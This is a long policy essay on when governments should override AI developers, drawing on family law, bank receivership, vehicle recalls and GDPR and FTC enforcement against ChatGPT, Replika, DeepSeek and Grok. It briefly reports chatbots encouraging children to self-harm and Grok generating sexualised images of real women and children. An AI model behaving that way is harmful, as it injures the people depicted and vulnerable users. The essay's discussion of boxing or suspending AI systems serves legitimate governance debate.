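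How high the threshold should be depends on who might get hurt. A stranger whose bank account is emptied by an AI agent never agreed to the risk or benefited from the model, which is a reason to intervene earlier than with a family. The state has less reason to intervene when adults choose to use a product and the risk falls only on them. If the users are children, *parens patriae* applies in its original form, except that the state is protecting a child from a company. For example, a regulator might order the maker of a companion chatbot to close the accounts of under-16s after the chatbot encouraged some of them to harm themselves. Most parents would probably support the order.

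### Who pays when something goes wrong

Parents answer mainly to family courts, while a developer answers to its shareholders, regulators, insurers and anyone who can sue it. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, note that companies have an incentive to pursue safety because unsafe AI exposes them to damages. One could argue that governments therefore need compulsory orders less for developers than for parents, but that depends on how much of the harm the company would pay for.

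Suppose a company makes $50 million a month from a model after running costs, and the model has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a month, four times what the company makes, so the company would withdraw the model if it had to pay for all the harm.

Now suppose the company would pay only a tenth of the harm, perhaps because it would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion or because most victims couldn't prove which model hurt them. Its expected cost is then $20 million a month, so it is $30 million a month better off if it refuses to withdraw the system. Everyone else bears the other $180 million. This can happen without anyone at the company being wicked or careless. Withdrawal is in the company's financial interest only when it expects to bear more than a quarter of the harm.

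Companies are more likely to make cheap fixes out of self-interest. Suppose a filter would cut the monthly risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and lose the company $5 million a month in sales. The company's expected cost from that risk would fall from $20 million to $2 million a month, so it would install the filter without being ordered to. Governments should therefore expect the hard disputes to be about withdrawal and expensive changes. A company that refuses a cheap fix either disagrees about the danger or expects to pay almost nothing for the harm.

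On the same figures, an order makes sense once the monthly chance of disaster passes 0.25 per cent, because expected harm then exceeds the company's earnings. A company that pays a tenth of the harm would not stop until the chance reached 2.5 per cent, so an order is most useful between those two points. Both are far below "more likely than not", so a regulator who had to show that a catastrophe was probable would nearly always act too late. Lord Wilson's test for predicting harm to children, a real possibility resting on proven facts, works better here.

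The calculation leaves out users, who often value a service at more than they pay for it. If users got another $175 million a month in value from this model, the total benefit would be $225 million and the model should stay on. The 1 per cent is also very uncertain, since there is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate it from. If the true figure were 0.1 per cent, the expected harm would be $20 million, and withdrawing the model would lose at least $30 million a month in net benefit. Most real disputes will depend on that probability, so it matters who estimates it.

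The way people talk about AI can also obscure who is responsible for what it does. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that responsibility looks less clear when people say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured it. Comparing a model to a child carries the same risk. Parents are not to blame for everything an adult son does, but he makes his own choices and can go to prison for them.

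### Knowledge, scale and reversibility

The developer usually knows its system best, because it has the test results, the logs of what customers did and the engineers who trained the model. In Charlie Gard's case, his parents knew him well, but the doctors who asked the court to intervene had stronger evidence on the medical question. With AI, the developer usually has stronger evidence than the authority seeking to intervene. An official who misreads a test could shut down a harmless system, so the developer's explanation deserves serious consideration.

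The company also holds most of the evidence against itself. If the law only raised the standard of proof, it would reward companies for telling regulators little. A better rule would require developers to hand over their test results and let independent specialists examine the model. Sometimes the government knows more, for instance when an intelligence agency has found a new way of attacking the model. Anthropic complained of this in June, according to the source who said it had asked what the threat was. An authority in that position can improve its decision by showing the developer its evidence.

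A parent's mistake may ruin one child's life, while a mistake by an AI developer, or by an official overseeing one, can affect millions of people on the same day. This scale isn't a reason to trust either the developer or the official more, but it is a reason to keep orders narrow and quick to correct. Regulators could also prepare more easily than family courts, which deal with many different households. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a regulator could study each of them before any emergency.

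A developer that has kept a hosted model's weights can switch it back on within hours, while the harm a halt prevents may be permanent, such as deaths. Weaker proof can therefore justify a short halt. But a halt can also harm the developer, because customers who move to a rival may never return, and a company could lose its place in such a fast-moving field in two months. The case for acting on weak evidence gets weaker each week the order lasts, and it doesn't apply to an order to delete a model.

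A family judge gains nothing by taking a child away, but a government may have a stake in its dispute with a developer, for instance because the developer supplies it, has criticised it or competes with a company it favours. This is the best argument for protecting developers, even ones that deserve no deference for their own sake. But requiring a government to prove a greater danger before it can intervene would not do much to stop a minister acting in bad faith, who could exaggerate or invent the danger. Published reasons and a prompt hearing before an independent judge would help more.

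### Dangerous dogs and failing banks

The law on dangerous animals is closer to AI in one way, because the animal mostly endangers people other than its owner. Since 1871, English magistrates have been able to order the owner of a dangerous dog to keep it under proper control or to have it destroyed. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, courts consider the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and whether the owner is a fit and proper person to have it. A court can let the dog live on condition that the owner muzzles it and keeps it on a lead, and can order its destruction if the owner fails to. A destruction order normally cannot be carried out until the time for an appeal has run out.

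AI law could copy several of these features. A conditional order lets the owner keep the dog but gives them a reason to comply. The owner's record counts because the same dog is safer with a careful person, and a developer's record of fixing faults could count too. But a magistrate usually has a bite or a frightening lunge to consider, while a regulator may have to judge a model that has hurt nobody so far and may have copies running in thousands of places.

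Bank regulation is a closer match for the problem in the worked sum. When a bank is nearly insolvent, its shareholders gain if a last gamble succeeds, while the deposit insurance fund takes much of the loss if it fails. American regulators must therefore take stronger measures as a bank's capital falls, before it runs out of money. Once its tangible equity, roughly the owners' stake, falls to 2 per cent of its assets, they must normally put it into receivership or the similar conservatorship within 90 days. A receiver takes control from the owners and sells or winds up the business.

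Regulators can take over a failing bank within a day of a run. On 9 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. The next morning, California's regulator closed the bank and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as receiver, and depositors had access to their money by Monday. American law gives a bank 30 days to ask a court to remove a receiver, so any hearing comes after the takeover.

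Receivership replaces the people who run a service while keeping the service going. A hospital that relies on a model might far rather have a new manager than a switched-off system. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has staff who know how to run a bank, while few officials could run a frontier model if its engineers quit. Anyone can calculate a bank's capital ratio, but there is no equivalent number for how dangerous a model is. A bank also accepts the possibility of receivership when it takes a charter and deposit insurance. A government that wanted the same power over developers would probably need to license them first.

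### If the AI system had interests of its own

Some philosophers take the parental comparison more literally and ask what a developer would owe to a system that could suffer. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that an AI with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering would deserve similar consideration to a human being. They add that its creators would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they chose to create it and chose what it would be like.

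Schwitzgebel and Garza answer the objection that a human-like robot owes its makers everything. They imagine a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily until his ninth birthday. The parents then decide that they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him, so they kill him painlessly, reasoning that they would never have had him if they had been bound to support him until he was 18. Schwitzgebel and Garza think it would be about as bad to end a human-like robot's life to save its $10 monthly running cost.

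They also say the comparison with parents has limits, because a system might have mature judgement from the start, and its maker might control its whole world and even its default level of happiness, a power more like a god's than a mother's. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, add the relation between an owner and a pet as another model. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) takes from parenthood the lesson that good parents want their children to live good lives, not only to be useful or compliant.

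MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) rejects the idea of special duties. It argues that parents favour their children because of hormones and deep impulse, and that no philosophical principle carries over to machines. We feel the same pull towards things that look like us, and the article notes that people give little moral weight to octopuses and their relatives, despite their intelligence. This explains why parents feel as they do, but the duty doesn't depend on the feeling, since a father who feels nothing for his daughter still has to feed her.

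Specialists disagree about whether any of this matters yet. Long and colleagues see a realistic possibility that some systems will be conscious or have robust agency by around 2035, and they warn that wrongly attributing these traits to AI systems, or wrongly denying them, could do grave harm. In a survey of 272 specialists, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one anonymous respondent called current designs "very probably welfare-irrelevant", while another thought catastrophically bad decisions about AI welfare were reasonably likely in the 2030s.

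If such a system existed, the developer's incentives would be worse than in the worked example. Long and colleagues observe that liability pushes companies towards safety but might not push them to protect a system's welfare. Nobody could sue on the system's behalf, so the developer would bear close to none of the harm instead of a tenth. They suggest borrowing from the committees that review research on people and animals, and expect that outside regulators will eventually be needed. An order to protect the system from its developer would be *parens patriae* in the ordinary sense, with the system in the child's place.

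It would be hard to know which orders helped the AI system. Suppose a regulator makes a company retrain a model so that it stops giving dangerous advice. Bradley and Saad count rewriting a conscious system's beliefs and goals as brainwashing, and *AI Welfare Risks* argues that restricting a system's behaviour could harm it. Parents also change a child's behaviour, but *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that a child who learns a lesson remains mostly or entirely the same person. Developers can alter a system much more deeply than parents can alter a child, or delete it.

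Protecting the system could also conflict with protecting the public. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *We Shouldn't "Box" Superintelligent AIs*, objects to testing a system with human-like rights by confining it in a simulated world, deceiving it and staging traumas for it. He argues that if anyone did this, it should be a government agency overseen by unbiased courts, and only if the risks were very large. A reader replied on the blog that parents "box" their children all the time because the children aren't ready for the real world. This seems a fair answer to his objection to confinement, but not to his objections to deception and staged traumas.

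Alexander and Simon (2026) offer the most detailed procedure in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, though they judge that today's language models don't qualify as persons. They distinguish suspension from destruction because a suspended system whose weights and state are intact can resume where it left off, so it loses its liberty only temporarily and continues to exist. In an emergency, the authority could suspend a system before a board of humans and AI persons reviewed the case. An agent, ideally one the system had chosen beforehand, would speak for it. At each later review, the government would have to justify continuing the suspension, perhaps by showing that no new technique could make the system safe without damaging its autonomy. Without those reviews, a suspension could last indefinitely, which Alexander and Simon treat as equivalent to deletion.

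The agent would do for the system what the guardian did for Charlie Gard. Asking the system would not be enough, since a developer could have trained it to agree. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry especially about systems built to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators.

Legislators are moving away from this idea, if they consider it at all. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare* reports that the main governance frameworks almost never mention digital minds and that some US states have already barred AI personhood. Those laws would probably stop a court from treating a model as a person with a guardian, but a legislature could still ban particular kinds of treatment, just as cruelty laws protect dogs without making them legal persons.

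## Recalls of cars, aircraft and driving software

Governments have far more experience overruling car makers than AI developers. A 1966 US law, which Congress later strengthened, lets the federal government make a manufacturer fix every car with the same dangerous fault. Because software now does some of the driving, the law also covers AI systems that millions of people use or meet on the road. California also requires companies that run driverless cars to hold a state permit. Federal officials can order a recall only if they have evidence that would stand up in court, but California can suspend a permit immediately and hear the company's objections later.

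### From a complaint to a recall order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the U.S. Department of Transportation, handles motor vehicle recalls. According to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a fault is a safety defect if it poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. Steering parts that suddenly break qualify, but a faulty air conditioner does not. The agency can act on a defect before anyone gets hurt.

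Cases often start with drivers' complaints or with the reports of deaths, injuries and warranty claims that manufacturers must file. NHTSA receives more than 6,000 complaints a month. Anyone may also petition for an investigation. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) summarises a September 2026 petition that offered three video clips as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

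Investigators rank problems on a grid of severity against frequency. In the example in NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a failure that gives no warning and could kill someone turns red at the second of five frequency levels. A failure that causes only minor injuries never does. If a problem looks serious enough, the case goes through these steps, though it can end at any of them:

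1. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators write to the manufacturer for technical documents and records of complaints.
2. If they need more, they open an engineering analysis, in which they can test cars and question rival manufacturers.
3. If they find enough evidence of a defect and the manufacturer still hasn't announced a recall, a panel of experts may review the case. NHTSA then sends a letter asking for a recall.
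4. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA may make an initial decision that a defect exists. It must publish a notice and send the manufacturer the information behind the decision.
5. The manufacturer may argue that there is no defect, or that the defect doesn't affect safety. Any other interested person may comment too.
6. NHTSA makes a final decision. If it finds a defect, it must order the manufacturer to tell owners and to repair or replace the car or refund its price.

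The rules in steps 4 to 6 come from the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. A manufacturer can challenge the order in federal court, and the government can sue a manufacturer that ignores it. NHTSA then has the burden of proof, so its evidence that the defect exists and affects safety must outweigh the manufacturer's. While the case is running, the government may use the U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce* to make the manufacturer write to owners, telling them that the government has found a defect and that the company disputes it.

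A car maker sees the evidence and argues its case before any order, and an independent judge can decide who is right. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would let an AI developer object only after an order is issued.

The procedures that protect car makers take time. In 2023 NHTSA asked ARC Automotive, an American parts maker, to recall tens of millions of airbag inflators after some had exploded and killed people. ARC refused. NHTSA made an initial decision against the company that September and held a public meeting in October. By the summer of 2024 it had revised that decision but had not made it final.

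### Why manufacturers seldom wait for an order

Few cases get as far as ARC's. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, but needed only 88 formal investigations. The recalls covered 38.6 million vehicles, as well as millions of tyres, car seats and other items.

Manufacturers find most faults before NHTSA gets involved. The law requires a company to report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. Other recalls happen at the agency's urging, during or after an investigation, and NHTSA calls these "influenced recalls".

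A manufacturer has several reasons to give in at that stage. If it resists, the government publishes the accusation, and owners may get a letter about it. If it loses in court, it may face penalties for not reporting the defect earlier. It also gains little by resisting when the repair is cheap, and a developer would likewise install a cheap safety filter voluntarily.

Recalls rose while formal investigations fell, which NHTSA attributes to its regular meetings with manufacturers. A less flattering explanation is that an agency that seldom opens formal cases may settle for whatever companies offer. The totals can't show which explanation is right because they count trivial and hard-won recalls equally.

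### Tesla's recall of February 2023

Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta could steer, brake and accelerate on city streets, but the driver had to watch it constantly and remained responsible. Michigan Public (2023) reported that NHTSA tested the feature and found "an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety" because it did not follow traffic law closely enough.

On 25 January 2023 the agency told Tesla of its concerns and asked it to file a recall. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the car might go through a junction on a light that had been yellow for some time, stop too briefly at a stop sign when nobody else was about, misjudge its speed where the limit changed, or drive straight on from a turn-only lane.

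Tesla and NHTSA met many times over the following days. On 7 February Tesla decided to recall 362,758 cars "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related, and of no injuries or deaths. As the remedy, Tesla expected to send the cars a free software update remotely within weeks. It planned to post letters to owners in mid-April, when many cars might already have the new version.

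Tesla called the recall voluntary, while NHTSA said that Tesla had acted "as required by law and after discussions" with the agency. Both descriptions are fair, because NHTSA had not ordered a recall but both sides knew that it could. In 13 days the agency obtained a change that Tesla thought unnecessary, without proving anything in court.

The recall made only a modest change, though. Drivers who already had the feature kept using it, and Tesla wrote the fix itself.

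### Later recalls, and fixes that may not have worked

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, again by remote update, to make their software check more strictly that drivers were paying attention. The recall followed an investigation into Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles. A few months later, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had been enough.

Such crashes still happen. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though investigators have not confirmed that the software was running.

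NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla's driving software handles fog, glare and dust, which can blind the cameras that the cars rely on. The agency is studying nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software did not promptly warn drivers that the cameras' view was impaired. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars, which could lead to a recall, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Tesla told the agency that newer updates would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

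Software makes it easy for a company to say that it has already solved a problem, because most cars may be running a new version by the time officials have finished studying the old one. The company may well be right, but somebody has to test the new version too, and the company usually has the data.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. It had already updated the whole fleet by then. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

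An ordinary recall often falls short because owners don't bring their cars in, and federal law does not require them to. A software recall can reach every car and still fail if the new version has the same fault. A mechanic can see that a cracked bolt has been replaced, but checking whether a car now stops for school buses takes a lot more driving.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, won approval in August 2023 to charge for rides in San Francisco around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, could only suspend or revoke a permit. It chose not to stop Cruise altogether and instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of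 the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them a video. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. It received the full recording ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the whole video, but that connection problems had probably interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

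On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date.

The second ground was useful to the DMV because officials who cannot trust a company's recordings have no good way to judge how likely another such crash is. If candour is a condition of the permit, they can act on a lack of it before estimating that risk. This rule is harsh on a company with a bad internet connection, but Cruise's staff could still have described what had happened.

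Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, although the order covered only California. In November it recalled 950 cars to change what they did after a collision. A year after that, it admitted filing a false report with NHTSA about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise never got its driverless permits back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 and kept the technology for driver assistance in its own cars. The suspension contributed to that decision by taking away Cruise's most important market, but the company had also been losing a great deal of money.

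### The Boeing 737 MAX

The DMV learned of the dragging from a source other than Cruise. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied much more heavily on the manufacturer when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, letting Boeing's own employees do much of the work. One 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software had pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

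China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the aircraft's second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA said on 12 March that it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, but it did so the next day, after new satellite data showed that the two flights that crashed had moved in similar ways.

The foreign regulators knew less about the aircraft than the FAA did, but they had not spent years accepting Boeing's account of it. They considered two crashes of a new model within five months enough reason to ground it temporarily, while the FAA waited for data that linked the crashes. The delay was only two or three days, and no third aircraft crashed in that time. Still, the episode suggests that proposals to test AI models before release, as aviation authorities test aircraft, depend heavily on who does the testing.

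### Suspending a permit and ordering a recall

A manufacturer can sell an ordinary new car in the United States without NHTSA's prior approval, because it certifies for itself that the car meets the federal safety standards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. That day, with the cars already on the road, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified them, as its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records.

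Under a permit system, a company must satisfy the authority before it can operate its cars, and must do so again if it loses its permit. The authority can stop the cars without first proving a defect to a judge.

In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The state's DMV quickly took away the company's permit. The federal regulator, NHTSA, then found that tiny rounding errors had caused the car's software to register a loss of position, which shut down the driving system less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. Pony.ai recalled three vehicles, and NHTSA accepted the corrected code as a sufficient remedy without requiring the cars to be taken off the road permanently.

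Both responses seem reasonable. The state stopped the cars because it did not yet know what was wrong, and the federal agency took the time to find that the fault was small. But the state's decision hurt Pony.ai more. California returned the company's permit by late 2022 on condition that a safety driver sat in the car, and Pony.ai has since moved its operations elsewhere.

An authority that can only suspend or revoke a permit may hesitate to do either. By June 2026 the California DMV had taken formal action against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. Under rules it adopted that April, it can limit the size of a fleet or where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can also restrict their hours or require a person in the car. A company can ask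 the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem.

The DMV restricted Waymo in November 2026. Waymo's cars had driven into freeway construction zones that spring. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) recounts that the company paused its freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 cars in June and let them back onto freeways in July. In early November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway police who were deliberately slowing the traffic.

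On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED, 2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo pointed out that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The DMV thought they were part of a pattern that Waymo's earlier fixes had not ended.

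To order a recall over the same disagreement, NHTSA would have had to gather evidence, hear Waymo's side and prepare to defend its finding in court. The DMV could act on its own judgment, and Waymo now has to persuade it. Waymo did not fight the order. It also took its cars off freeways in other states, and on 19 November it filed a federal recall for the closed-lane fault before it had finished the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

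Waymo's cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, so the restriction costs the company far less than the suspension cost Cruise. That makes it easier to justify on the evidence of a few incidents in which nobody was hurt. Its main weakness is that the DMV, which imposed it, also decides when it ends. A cautious or hostile official could keep asking for more data while the company lost business. An English emergency protection order lapses after eight days unless a court extends it. California could set a longer limit, perhaps 60 days, after which the DMV would have to justify the restriction again before an independent judge.

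Most AI developers need no permit to release a chatbot or an image generator, so officials have no permit to suspend. Regulators who wanted to stop such a system have had to use powers from laws written for other purposes.

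## Regulators using older laws: ChatGPT in Italy, deleted models and Grok

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect in 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It applies to anyone who processes personal data. Processing covers almost anything a company does with information about people, including collecting it, storing it and training a model on it. Article 58 allows each country's data protection authority to limit or ban processing. A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so a ban on processing in practice shuts the chatbot down.

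### Italy's limit on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' personal data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading press reports. On 30 March its president, acting alone under an urgency rule, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) sets out the Garante's findings. OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but the company did not check users' ages.

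The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and was to last while the Garante investigated. OpenAI, which had 20 days to explain itself, blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate. The block kept Italians' new messages out of the system, but people elsewhere continued to use a model that OpenAI had probably trained in part on information about Italians.

OpenAI got its hearing afterwards. Its managers met the Garante's four members by video on 5 April, six days after the order, and the members ratified the president's decision on 8 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions:

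1. Publish a notice telling everyone whose data OpenAI had used for training, including people who had never used ChatGPT, how it used that data.
2. Give people in Italy a way to object to that use of data OpenAI had obtained from others.
3. Give them a way to have false statements about themselves corrected, or their data erased if correction was technically impossible.
4. Show users the privacy notice before they register, and show it to existing users when they return.
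5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on "legitimate interest", a ground that requires a company to weigh its own needs against people's rights.
6. If it chose legitimate interest, let users object to training on their data.
7. Ask all returning users their age and turn away those who gave an age under 18.
8. Submit a plan for real age checks by 31 May and start carrying it out by 30 September.
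9. Run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May.

OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven conditions, and the Garante would suspend the limit as soon as it did. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, just over four weeks after the order. A foreign company has 60 days to challenge such a decision in court, so ChatGPT was back before OpenAI's deadline to sue.

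### The fine and the Court of Rome

The last two conditions fell due after ChatGPT's return, when the Garante had less leverage. In November 2024 it found that OpenAI had never run the campaign. It also found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training its models, had explained too little to users and had not checked their ages. It fined the company €15 million and ordered a new campaign lasting six months. Chiara (2025) records that by then OpenAI had settled on legitimate interest as its legal basis, let users opt out of training and given people a way to object to it.

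OpenAI went to court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company supplied a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million. The guarantee let OpenAI wait for a ruling without paying, while ensuring that the state could collect the money if it won. A year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante had no jurisdiction to make it.

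The judge's reason was the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company based in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority. When the Garante opened its formal case in January 2024, OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU. Three weeks later the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as one. The Garante sent Ireland the breaches it thought were continuing and kept those it thought were over. The judge relied on an opinion from the board that coordinates Europe's privacy authorities and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland. If the case were split, a court would have to examine the breaches in detail before it could say who was allowed to investigate them. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

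Christakis and Monga (2026) object in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the Irish authority probably has no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, so perhaps nobody can now punish OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT. They point out that a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and that under the court's reasoning its makers could end every case by opening an EU office a month before the first fine. The judge had a fair point about settling jurisdiction first, but a company should not be able to pick its regulator after the investigation has started, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

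The ruling matters less for emergency orders. It concerned the fine, not the 2023 limit, and the judge noted that Article 66 of the GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures for up to three months when it must act urgently. So the Garante could probably still temporarily stop a chatbot whose maker is based in Dublin.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled fine as the only final GDPR penalty in Europe over the launch of generative AI. But OpenAI had changed its product within weeks of the temporary limit. A company that loses users every day its service is stopped has a reason to settle, whereas it can contest a fine for years without losing users.

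### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had used the same emergency power in February 2023 against Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka, because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Luka had no age check. The Garante fined the company €5 million in 2025.

In January 2025 the Garante limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, which people had downloaded millions of times within days (Garante, 2026). In reply to its questions, the companies had said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The limit was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. An order that ends when a company meets certain conditions can last indefinitely if the company won't discuss them. The order also covers only the companies' own service. DeepSeek publishes its models'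 weights, so an Italian firm can run a copy on its own servers without sending anything to China.

### Deleting the model

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers mainly under a 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Since 2021 it has made several companies delete models as well as data.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, it told users that it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they chose this, but most of them could not switch it off. It also used their photos to develop face recognition software for other businesses, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In January 2021 Everalbum agreed to delete the photos from closed accounts and any models it had built with users' photos.

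In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, its diet app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the app had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission, which a separate law on children's privacy forbids. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and the models built from them, and not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company said it disagreed with the allegations.

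Deletion is the strongest form of withdrawal because the company loses the model itself. A company can resume a blocked service, but after deletion it has to train a new model, which may not be as good without the old data. The loss also depends on how much of the model came from the wrongly obtained data. Engineers can't yet reliably remove the influence of one batch of data from a large trained model, so if a developer had collected 1 per cent of its training text unlawfully, a deletion order might destroy the value of the other 99 per cent as well.

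The FTC got its deletions without proving anything, although one might expect a remedy this drastic to need the most proof. *Santosky* required stronger evidence before a court could permanently end parents' rights. The FTC used consent orders, in which a company accepts terms to end the case, usually without admitting fault, and faces penalties if it later breaks them. An earlier deletion order, in 2019, was also uncontested. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, had gone bankrupt and did not answer the complaint.

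It is unclear whether a court would let the FTC order a company to delete a model over its objections. The argument in favour is that a company shouldn't keep what it made by breaking the law. But in 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the FTC could not use its power to seek injunctions to make a company hand back money, because the statute did not mention repayment. The statute doesn't mention deleting models either, though a court could still see deletion as an ordinary part of an order to stop misusing data.

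The companies that settled had fairly little to lose. Everalbum, which had changed its name to Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that did not use Ever users' photos, and Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition in 2020. A developer whose main product was at stake would have strong reason to fight rather than settle.

An authority that acts before training finishes may not need to order a model deleted. In August 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train the Grok chatbot. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended that September. The Irish authority had also persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train on posts from Facebook and Instagram. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the pause lasted nearly a year, and Meta resumed with clearer notices and easier ways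 to object.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry that began in the summer, asking about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. A safety incident could become a consumer protection case if a company had promised customers safeguards that it didn't have. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to changes in how it designs its models, but the subpoenas can't require such changes. To require them, the FTC would have to negotiate a settlement or win a case.

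### Grok and the undressed photographs

Around the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people. Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, runs inside X and as a separate app. It undressed women and children in the pictures and posted the results publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for its figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

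On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications minister called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights, according to VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*.

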